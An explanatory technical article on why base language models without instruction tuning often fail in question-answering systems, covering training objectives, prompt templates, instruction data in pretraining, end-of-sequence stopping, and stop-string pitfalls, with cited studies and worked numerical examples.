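# Base language models without instruction tuning in question-answering systems: why they fail and when to use them

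## Base models, instruction-tuned models and what a question-answering system needs

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, either a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Most language models that people talk to have had further training to respond to requests. Developers who publish model weights often release both versions. Each saved version of the weights is a checkpoint. A checkpoint with the further training is a tuned model, though vendors label it "instruct", "chat" or "aligned".

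A question-answering system is software that takes a question and returns an answer to a person or another program. It can run on a base model or an instruction-tuned one. With a base model, it often fails in ways that have little to do with the model's knowledge. It may return a second question, a correct answer followed by a page of unrelated text, or output that the next program cannot read.

### Predicting the next token

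Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, builds up the training objective from a single sentence. Given "The quick brown fox", a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to one, and training should raise the probability of "jumps". The next step does the same for "over", given the five words before it, and so on to the end. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is a hopelessly small number, so one takes logarithms and adds them instead. With the sign flipped, the sum is the pretraining loss, which training makes as small as it can:

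$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the formula, $x_t$ is token number $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. If the model gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, each token of the text would add 10.37. Every token of every document contributes to the loss, whether the document is an encyclopedia article, a forum argument or an exam paper with no answers.

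Nothing in that formula refers to a user. A base model is used by giving it the beginning of a text, which it continues. For example, it continues "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, this repeats until the model generates an end-of-sequence token, which tells the software that the output is finished, or until the text fills the context window, the maximum length the model can handle.

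A base model can answer questions. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a prompt that ends with a question about the capital of France and the label "Answer:". This pattern is common in written text, so "Paris" is a likely continuation. But the training text also contains debates, unfinished questions and quoted mistakes, and the model has learned to continue those too.

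### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of requests and responses. Before training, software puts each pair into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's text and the response begin. Plain labels such as "User:" would usually work as markers, but Patel points out that a user's question may itself contain the label, so developers create new special tokens instead.

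The model still learns by predicting the next token. What usually changes is which tokens count:

$$L_{\text{tune}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to the response} \\ 0 & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to the prompt} \end{cases}$$

This form, with its factor of 1 or 0, follows *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the paper that introduced the Tülu family of tuned models. The model still reads the question, which is part of $x_{<t}$ for every response token, but the loss doesn't include its predictions of the question's tokens. For the pair "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Canberra", most of the pretraining loss would come from the words of the question, while the tuning loss comes from "Canberra" and, usually, the end-of-sequence token after it.

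In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) call the masked loss the most commonly used one. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation lists it as the default for data with separate prompts and completions, but developers have to switch it on for data made up of whole conversations.

Instruction tuning usually computes the training loss on response tokens only, which may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, giving prompt tokens and response tokens different weights in the loss, between 0 and 1. On the average of five benchmarks, the usual setting never came first, and the best setting beat it by about 6.55% in relative terms. The gain in practice is likely to be smaller, because they chose the best of 35 settings for each model and dataset using the same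 benchmark scores they reported. The usual setting was one of the 35, so the gain could hardly have been negative.

Preference tuning typically comes next. It trains the model towards responses that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate higher. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They first instruction-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each output a score that reproduced the rankings. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, its loss is

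$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 2 points means that the reward model expects a contractor to prefer the first response about 88% of the time. In the last step the language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the weights towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the instruction-tuned starting point. Later methods such as direct preference optimization train on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

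### One question on its way through a system

Suppose a travel site keeps a database of bridges, and a program must find the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened from a passage about it. The program's instruction specifies a four-digit year as the answer, or the word "unknown" if the passage does not give one.

1. The software assembles the instruction, the passage and the question into one text. For a tuned model it wraps them in the chat template. If it also searched for the passage itself, developers speak of retrieval-augmented generation.
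2. The model generates. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule picks one, for example always the most probable.
3. Something ends the generation: the end-of-sequence token, a stop string (a piece of text at which the serving software cuts off the output), or a cap on the number of tokens.
4. Answer extraction picks the answer out of the generated text. In this system a simple rule takes the first four-digit number or the word "unknown", whichever comes first. Other systems give the job to a second model.
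5. The software displays the answer or, in this case, writes it into the database.

The table illustrates how each kind of checkpoint might respond. The outputs are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | How long did construction take? Who was the chief engineer? Worksheet 4, revised 1998. Now read the next passage and | 1932 |
| What ended it | The cap on tokens | The end-of-sequence token |
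| What extraction returned | 1998 | 1932 |

A base model given a passage followed by a question can reasonably guess that the text is a reading exercise. A person who saw its output would notice the problem at once, but the system can store a wrong year in its database without any stage raising an error.

The first stage can also spoil a tuned model's output. Sebastian Raschka warns that a tuned model can perform poorly when the template differs from the one used in its training. Some base models ship with a chat template, and Hugging Face tells developers who tune them to set the end-of-sequence token to the one the template uses, or responses will not end properly.

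### What makes an answer usable

A usable answer must address the question, come to an end, be readable by the receiving software, and obey the conditions stated in the request. The worksheet in the table fails all four requirements. Real outputs often fail only some of them, and the repair depends on which. For example, a stop string can cut off an answer that runs on, but it can't fix one that never addressed the question.

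The third and fourth requirements, format and conditions, are easy to confuse. Format is the structure the next program needs to read the output, such as valid JSON, a common notation for structured data. Conditions are what the request specifies, such as a word limit or a language. An important condition is abstention, which means declining to answer when the permitted sources do not contain the answer. Ouyang and colleagues included this condition in their prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, by telling the models to reply "Not in background" in those cases.

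A usable answer can still be wrong, as it would have been if the tuned model in the example had generated "1923". Models also produce correct answers that don't meet the system's requirements. Hugging Face's documentation shows a small tuned model that is asked for the capital of France in one word and returns "The capital of France is Paris." A program that compares the whole output with "Paris" would mark this as an error. Similarly, if the passage about the bridge never mentioned the opening, a model that output 1932 based on its pretraining would have the year right but still fail, because the system requires "unknown" in that case.

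For this reason Sebastian Raschka recommends testing factual accuracy and adherence to instructions separately. An exact-match score, which counts an answer only if it matches the reference word for word, does not separate them, because a model gets zero whether it has not learned the year or has learned it but writes a worksheet.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, there was no instruction-tuned version, so users steered it with prompts. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with three kinds of prompts, without changing its weights. Zero-shot prompts described the task but gave no worked examples, one-shot prompts gave one, and few-shot prompts typically gave 10 to 100.

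On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, it scored 14.4% with no examples in the prompt, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with a few. Going from no examples to a few doubled its score on Natural Questions, from 14.6% to 29.9%, but raised its TriviaQA score only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had learned from. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the 27-point gap on WebQuestions, because adding examples to the prompt closed it.

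OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that users could coax GPT-3 into performing tasks with carefully engineered prompts, and announces InstructGPT as the new default for OpenAI's customers. The company described the tuning that produced InstructGPT as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

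The evidence for the switch came from human judges. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select them. The contractors compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, had about the same preferences.

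The few-shot version of GPT-3 used one general-purpose prefix for stories, summaries and questions alike. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the team used the reward model's scores to choose between their results. A developer with a single task could write examples that fit it much better. Ouyang and colleagues also worried that the test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because they were written with InstructGPT in mind. They repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to bad prompting.

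One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper, of a kind that a question-answering system might receive, asks what a certain list does in a short piece of code. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options and no answer, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, and they report that GPT-3 does answer the question about half of the time.

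The 85% preference rate comes from models that have long since been replaced, and even for those models it is limited evidence of how well they answer questions. It measures which output a reader liked better, and a reader can skip a stray paragraph that would break a parser. Only about 15% of the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset were questions to answer, while close to half asked for open-ended writing. The judges had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted. Most comparisons had only one judge, and where several judges looked at the same outputs, they agreed about 73% of the time. A preference rate also doesn't establish accuracy. The judges found that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks tied to a given text (21% against 41%), but GPT-3 scored higher on some public reading tests, including SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, when neither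 model had examples in its prompt.

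## Why a base model continues a question instead of answering it

A base model continues a question based only on the text so far, and a question on its own could come from many kinds of document, not all of which put the answer next. For example, GPT-3 continued a question about a piece of code by adding four multiple-choice options. This was a plausible continuation because nothing in the prompt ruled out an exam paper.

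### One question, many documents

Take "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" with nothing before or after it. On a quiz sheet, another question follows. In a forum post, the writer goes on to explain why they want to know. In a list of frequently asked questions (an FAQ), the answer follows. The training text contains all of these, so the model spreads its probability over all of them, and the chance of an answer is a weighted average:

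$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\; P(\text{answer} \mid x, d)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $d$ is a document type, and $P(d \mid x)$ is the weight of that type given the prompt. The formula describes the model's overall predictions after training on a mixture of document types. The model need not contain a list of those types.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, first for the bare question and then for the same question with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it.

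| Kind of document | Weight, bare question | Chance of an answer next | Weight, with "Q:" and "A:" | Chance of an answer next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz sheet | 50% | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| Forum post | 30% | 20% | 4% | 80% |
| FAQ | 20% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| All three together | 100% | **27%** | 100% | **88%** |

For the bare question, the total is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90, or about 27%. A system that samples from these probabilities would get an answer in about one run in four, however reliable the model's "1932" is when it does answer. The InstructGPT paper notes that GPT-3 answered the code question about half of the time, which is consistent with this explanation.

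The new weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose that 2% of questions on quiz sheets have the "Q:" and "A:" layout, compared with 1% in forum posts and 30% in FAQs. Multiplying the old weights by these shares gives 0.010, 0.003 and 0.060, and dividing each by their sum gives the new weights. The FAQ's weight rises from 20% to 82%, which alone would raise the chance of an answer from 27% to 75%. The rest of the gain comes from the position of the "A:", because the text after it is almost always an answer, even in a forum post, though a quiz sheet may still leave a blank line for the pupil.

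The model's own output becomes part of the text and shifts the weights in the same way, so continuing with another question makes an answer less likely to follow. Suppose the model continues the bare question with "How long did construction take?", and that a second question follows the first in 80% of quiz sheets, 10% of forum posts and 2% of FAQs. The quiz sheet's weight then rises from 50% to 92%, and the chance that an answer comes next falls to about 7%.

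If the decoding rule instead always takes the most probable token, the system gives the same output on every run, and the totals in the table don't determine which output that is. The 73% for everything other than an answer may be split among "How", "Who", "What" and a line break, while most of the 27% for an answer goes to a single opening word. A small change to the prompt can switch the system from never answering to always answering.

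### What the continuations look like

An example in the *Guide* for QSTN, a library that runs questionnaires on language models, shows how much the end of the prompt matters. The small model Qwen3-0.6B-Base received a prompt with the headings "Study context:" and "Survey question:", a question about what one would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon, and four lettered options. The model continued with a remark about the percentage of people who chose each option. When the prompt ended with "Answer: (", it generated the letter A.

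The two headings made the prompt more orderly, but a report about a survey also has headings and need not answer the questions it lists. A label helps if it makes an answer the likely continuation. This demonstration used one question on one very small model, and because a question about taste has no correct answer, it illustrates only the form of the output. QSTN also warns that such prompt endings guide the model but don't guarantee its output.

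Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, came across the same behaviour in larger models while studying how varied a model's outputs are. They compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on maths, coding, sentence completion and story writing tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 outputs per prompt. An appendix describes what they call "completion traps", in which a base model extends the text of the task.

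One of these prompts asks for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a 15-hour course load. The three base models continued it as follows:

- Llama-3.1-8B asked, "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" A textbook could easily put that question after a case study.
- Gemma-3-12B added marking rules, with partial credit for good ideas that might just work.
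- Qwen3-8B wrote the start of what looks like another assignment, about how to "entice donors".

None of the outputs contained advice for Clara. The Llama and Gemma outputs would suit an assignment sheet, so a filter for broken or repetitive text would let them through.

Coding prompts failed in a different way. Many of them ended with a closing code fence, the line of three backticks that marks the end of a block of code, and the base models often generated nothing after it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such a fence often ends a document in the training text, so the models sensibly predict the end-of-sequence token and the output is empty. They removed the closing fences from the prompts before measuring. Empty outputs are easier to handle in a question-answering system because software can check for them with one line of code, while detecting that a fluent sentence is a new question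 about Clara takes a second model or a person.

Tuned models make the opposite mistake. When Cheng and colleagues sent them an unfinished sentence through the chat template, the models sometimes commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted instead of completing the sentence. The appendix includes sample outputs only for the base models and gives no counts of either mistake.

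### How often base models answer a bare question

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, counted how often base models answer a question instead of continuing it. They were studying how to train a base model by reinforcement learning without instruction tuning it first, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. The method rewards correct answers, so the model can't learn from it if it never produces one.

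The researchers took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gave them to six base models, all from 2024. Three belong to the Qwen2.5 family: the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The others were Llama-3.1-8B and two DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. They tried three layouts:

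1. **No template.** The prompt is the question and nothing else.
2. **The R1 template.** An introduction in plain words describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers. The question follows the label "User:", and the prompt ends with "Assistant:" and a tag that opens the reasoning.
3. **The Qwen-Math template.** This is a chat template, with special tokens around each turn. It tells the model to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box.

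A second model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each output as either an attempt to answer, however poor, or a continuation of the text. The answering rate is the share of outputs labeled as attempts.

The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, and Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. It was also by far the largest of the six, with 685 billion parameters, so a model can be large and capable and still tend to continue questions instead of answering them.

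In a further test, each model used the prompt layout that worked best for it and had eight attempts at every question. All six, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, produced enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. The models that continued bare questions could solve problems once the prompt made a solution the likely continuation.

These rates come only from competition math problems, which often appear in textbooks and on websites with a worked solution right below them. The MATH training set is also public, so some of the models may have been trained on these same problems and their solutions. A customer's question about a late parcel has no published solution like this, so a developer shouldn't expect Qwen2.5's 100% to carry over to it. Qwen3-8B, a later base model from the same family, failed to answer the prompt about Clara.

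### The right prompt for one base model is the wrong one for another

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from the answering rate by running the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five maths benchmarks, always taking the most probable token and stopping after 3,000 tokens. They added a fourth prompt, the traditional one with four worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

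| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average of five | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of five | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 7B model scored 38.2 or 0.0 with the same weights, depending on the text around the question. The R1 template, which helped the Llama and DeepSeek models to answer, reduced its score to 0.0. Missing knowledge of mathematics can't explain that result, but the score isn't enough to tell whether the model failed to answer or answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

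Worked examples had raised GPT-3's scores on factual questions, in one case by 27 points. Here the bare question beat four examples by 14 points on average, and by 7 on MATH500. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used no template for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B base model because it did clearly better that way than with the other prompts they had tried. The effect is therefore not limited to small models or to the maths versions.

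The damage from a badly chosen template is also reversible. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning with each of the three templates. The starting scores were far apart, but with a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning in such experiments comes from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

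Chat markup can make a base model produce gibberish. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, gave chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the output became incoherent at the level of single tokens. They attributed this to the special tokens, which the base checkpoint could not parse. A label such as "User:" consists of ordinary tokens that are common in the training text, but if a special token never occurs there, the model can't learn what usually follows it. The researchers switched to plain text, opening each prompt with "Answer the following question."

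They took the gibberish as a sign that the chat format comes from later training and is not a property of the base weights. That is reasonable for their checkpoint, but it doesn't hold for base models in general. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 26.5% of its answers right with a chat template full of special tokens, which it could not have done by producing gibberish. The two models differ in size, generation and subject, and quite possibly in how much chat-formatted text their pretraining included. A base model's files may also include a chat template even if the model never saw one in training, so a developer has to run a few prompts and read the output to find out whether the template works.

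The problem also affects research that compares base and tuned models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that words such as "philosophy" and "reality" appeared in about a third of the tuned model's replies to introspective questions and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. But the tuned model received chat-formatted prompts and the base model received plain ones, which the researchers acknowledge may explain some of the difference.

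### Instruction data in pretraining

Why would a base model do best on a question with nothing around it? Liu and colleagues point out that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer pairs of the kind used for chat models. Their hypothesis is that the developers joined each question $q$ directly to its answer $o$ and trained on the result as ordinary text. The pretraining loss on such a text splits into two parts:

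$$-\log p_\theta(q, o) = -\log p_\theta(q) \;-\; \log p_\theta(o \mid q)$$

The second part is the loss that instruction tuning minimizes. A model can therefore learn much of what instruction tuning teaches from training that its developers correctly call next-token prediction. In the bridge example, the pairs add a fourth kind of document, in which a question stands alone and is always followed by its answer. With enough pairs, the model will usually continue a bare question with an answer. An unfamiliar template makes the text look like a different kind of document, which would explain why templates hurt these models.

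This is still a hypothesis about what Qwen's developers did. Liu and colleagues tested a related idea by training Llama-3.2-3B further on joined questions and answers. The model then gained much more from reinforcement learning than it did without that training. Further training on mathematical text without that layout also helped, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the question-answer pairs.

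Estimates by Cheng and colleagues suggest the same about the newer Qwen3. They measured how many plausible next tokens a model has, on average, as it writes. On maths problems, tuning barely changed the figure for Qwen3-8B, from 1.23 to 1.17, but lowered it from 3.57 to 1.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.56 to 1.16 for Gemma-3-12B. On story writing, Qwen3-8B's figure fell from 3.57 to 2.28. By this measure, the Qwen3 base model already resembled a tuned model when it did maths, but much less so when it wrote stories. Heavy training on solved problems would produce such a pattern, though Cheng and colleagues don't attribute it to pretraining data.

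Qwen is not the only base model whose pretraining includes instruction data. Developers commonly end pretraining with an annealing phase, in which they lower the learning rate and use more carefully selected text. This text typically contains a larger share of instruction-following data, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data. The researchers included instruction-like data in their own annealing mixture to familiarize their models with the kind of task in the evaluation. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) lists three Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B as having no instruction data in pretraining, and three Qwen2.5 models as having some in the annealing phase. Any such list depends on what developers disclose, which is often very little.

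Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili measured the effect directly in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They continued pretraining a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint in two runs of 50,000 steps each. One run used only natural text, and the other used the same recipe plus 7% instruction data.

| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
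|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

Both checkpoints would count as base models, but a buyer comparing their scores would think one was much better. It is less clear what caused the gains. For MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the software compared the probabilities of the listed options and the model wrote nothing, so a greater readiness to answer can't directly explain the higher scores. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, from which a program extracts the answer. The GSM8K score more than doubled, and part of that increase could well come from the model answering when it would otherwise have continued the text. Li and colleagues did not measure how often each checkpoint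 answered, which would have settled the question.

HellaSwag is the only test in the table that measures plain continuation, and the only one where the score fell. The models that Bilibili released don't suggest that instruction data caused the drop. The released version with instruction data scored 18 points higher on HellaSwag than the version without it, and averaged 64.92 across six benchmarks, compared with 50.61.

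Developers can also pretrain a base model entirely on instructions and answers. *FineInstructions* (2026) converted pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document, and pretrained models on those pairs instead of the original text. Each pair was labeled "Instruction:" and "Answer:", and one of the datasets had about 300 billion tokens. The resulting models are base models in the sense that they have only been trained to predict the next token, but all of their training text consists of answered requests.

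A base model is usually defined by the training stages it has skipped. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing reasoning in base models, reserves the term for models that have had only pretraining, which can include a late phase on selected text. This definition is easy to apply, but it ignores what the pretraining text contained and doesn't predict what a checkpoint will do with a bare question. When given such a question, models behave like base models to different degrees, with DeepSeek-V3-Base near one end of the range and Qwen2.5-Math near the other.

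At least one developer, the American company Arcee AI, has released a checkpoint specifically to provide a base model without instruction data. Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large* that most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in". It published three checkpoints from a single training run of a model with about 400 billion parameters. Trinity-Large-Preview has had light instruction tuning. Trinity-Large-Base is the model at the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is the model at 10 trillion tokens, before annealing began. Its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists its instruction data as "None". VentureBeat reported that developers typically introduce such data in the second and third phases of pretraining, which TrueBase did not go through.

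TrueBase is still a capable model. With five examples in the prompt, it scores 78.5% on MMLU, whether the software compares the options' probabilities or reads the answer from generated text. With eight examples, it scores 80% on GSM8K. The model card does not report how often it answers a question given on its own. Comparing TrueBase with Trinity-Large-Base would not isolate the effect of instruction data, because Trinity-Large-Base was also trained on seven trillion more tokens and went through annealing. Bilibili's two runs are much better matched for isolating that effect, though their model is far smaller.

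TrueBase may have trained on questions and answers even though its instruction data is listed as "None". Arcee AI says the dataset for the full run included over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it produced by having models rephrase existing documents. A rephrased page can easily take the form of questions and answers without anyone labeling it as instruction data. The ordinary web also has plenty of FAQs and solved exercises, so TrueBase will presumably answer some bare questions.

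## Why a base model does not stop after the answer

After a base model answers the bridge question with "1932", it tends to keep writing because most documents that contain an answer continue past it.

### Where pretraining puts the end-of-sequence token

Before pretraining, developers join documents into long sequences, usually with an end-of-sequence token between documents. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so it learns where documents end. On an FAQ page with twenty questions, another question follows each of the first nineteen answers, and a footer probably follows the last.

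The token is also rare. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a case study from the Chinese company Baidu in which it made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or one in every 1,000. In instruction tuning, by contrast, the token usually follows every response, even one as short as "Canberra".

### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose that each token after the answer has the same chance $p$ of being the end-of-sequence token. The output runs at least $n$ tokens too long if none of the first $n$ tokens ends it:

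$$P(\text{at least } n \text{ extra tokens}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a base model has a constant chance $p = 0.01$ of stopping at each token after the answer, about 37% of its outputs ($0.99^{100}$) would run at least 100 tokens too long. The average excess would be $(1-p)/p$, or 99 tokens.

| Chance of ending at each token | Ends right after the answer | At least 10 tokens too long | At least 100 tokens too long | Average excess in tokens |
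|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 999 |
| 1% | 1% | 90% | 37% | 99 |
| 10% | 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | 9 |
| 80% | 80% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.25 |

Only the second column matters for a program that compares the whole output with "1932". Raising the chance of stopping from 1% to 10% would eliminate nearly all very long outputs, but 90% of answers would still have extra text after them.

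The chance that the text ends is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and higher after a full stop, so a model that goes past the answer may not reach another likely ending until the paragraph is over. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) illustrate how this chance varies in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* with two training sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl". The text may well end after "boy", but once a comma follows, the chance of ending has to drop sharply.

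The formula also assumes that the software samples from the model's full probabilities. Many systems instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and a token with a 1% chance is hardly ever the most probable. Other common rules sample only from the most probable tokens, which can also exclude the end-of-sequence token. Choi and colleagues build on an earlier proof that a standard language model can generate endless text under any of these rules, because the end-of-sequence token may never be among the candidates. If the software sampled from the full probabilities and that token always had a 1% chance, the text would always end eventually.

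Greedy decoding can also help. If the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 60% right after the answer, greedy decoding always stops there, while plain sampling continues past the answer 40% of the time.

### A training bug at Baidu

Baidu's researchers continued pretraining an existing checkpoint on 200 billion tokens, half of them general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. Scores rose on 15 of their 16 benchmarks, including from 29.52 to 43.04 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The score fell only on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 47.27 to 25.14. The model seemed to have become worse at multi-step reasoning.

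BBH is unusually strict about answer format, and the scorer marks about 94% of its items by exact match. Li and colleagues at Baidu therefore took the 5,545 items with a fixed set of possible answers, such as option letters, and counted how often the extracted response began with the correct answer and how often the scorer then accepted that response.

| | Before continued pretraining | After 200 billion tokens | Same training, bug fixed |
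|---|---|---|---|
| Response opens with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Scorer accepts such a response | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
| Accuracy on the 5,545 items | 50.30% | 25.86% | 69.09% |
| Score on all of BBH | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |

The third row is the product of the first two (0.5039 × 0.9982 = 50.30%, and 0.6925 × 0.3734 = 25.86%). The model became 19 points better at finding the answer, but its accuracy nearly halved. If the scorer had accepted correct openings as often as before, accuracy would have been about 69%.

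The scorer rejected these responses because more text followed the answer. This happened in 62.66% of responses that opened correctly, compared with 0.18% before. In about 60% of these cases, the extra text began with the marker that opens a new web document in Baidu's training data. In one response, "So the answer is Yes." was immediately followed by a forum page about calculating expected returns.

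The training data had end-of-sequence tokens in the right places between documents, but the training code masked the loss on them, just as instruction tuning masks the loss on the user's question. The token still appeared in the model's context, but training never raised its probability. At every other position, training lowered it by raising the probability of the correct token at the expense of all the others. The stray web pages fit this explanation. The model apparently still predicted that the document was over but could no longer produce the end-of-sequence token, so it generated the text that normally follows it.

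To confirm the cause, the researchers repeated the training with the same data and settings but restored the loss on that one token. BBH rose to 66.44, well above the original checkpoint. The share of responses that opened with the correct answer barely changed, from 69.25% to 69.31%, so almost all of the recovery on these items came from the model stopping after its answer. The coding benchmark HumanEval also gained nearly 10 points over the faulty run, and no benchmark dropped by a full point.

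This was a training bug. It isolates the mechanism very well, but it doesn't measure how often base models in general run on. All three checkpoints came from next-token pretraining, and two of them almost never left extra text after a correct answer. Those two may have run on more often than the table shows, because it counts only text that remained after answer extraction.

### Stop strings and length caps

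A developer using a base model can choose a stop string instead of relying on the end-of-sequence token. If the prompt for the bridge question uses "Q:" and "A:", the software can cut the output at the next "Q:" or at the first line break. This works if unwanted text starts in a predictable way and the stop string never occurs inside an answer.

When Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models, added the reading test DROP, its evaluation software used a full stop as the stop string. The software therefore cut an answer such as 12.25 down to 12. About 10% of the correct answers were decimal numbers, and none of the models examined got any of them right. Those models, such as Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B, are now old, but developers can still make the same mistake.

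The same stop string also let through too much text. The better models copied the layout of the worked examples in the prompt, so after the answer they left a blank line and began an invented passage for the next question. The software cut them off only at the first full stop in that passage. In one case the correct answer was 10, and the model output 10 followed by a sentence about a 2011 census. The scorer gave no credit because it didn't recognize the 10 as a number with a line break directly after it. Models that followed the examples well could therefore score lower than models that didn't.

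Hugging Face cut each stored output at its first line break and recomputed the scores, which then agreed well with the models' performance on other tests. The cut removed the invented passages but couldn't restore the missing decimals. More than half of the examples would have needed a new run, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

A user reported a similar fault with the school maths test GSM8K in a forum thread titled *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*. One of the stop strings was a colon. A model worked out three typing speeds, wrote that it would add them and divide by three, and then wrote a colon. The software stopped the model at the colon, so the correct average of 52 never appeared.

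A line break as the stop string would not have cut the answer off at that colon or at the decimals, but it cuts any answer with several lines down to the first one. It also returns an empty output if the model begins with a line break. "Q:" avoids both problems but misses a continuation that begins with "Passage:". Developers have to choose a stop string that fits their own prompt and then read some outputs to check it.

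A length cap guarantees that generation ends and limits the compute it uses, but the cap doesn't depend on where the answer ends. A five-token cap might be enough when the answer is a year, but it would cut off a list of bridges. If the chance of ending is 1% per token, about 13% of outputs reach a 200-token cap.

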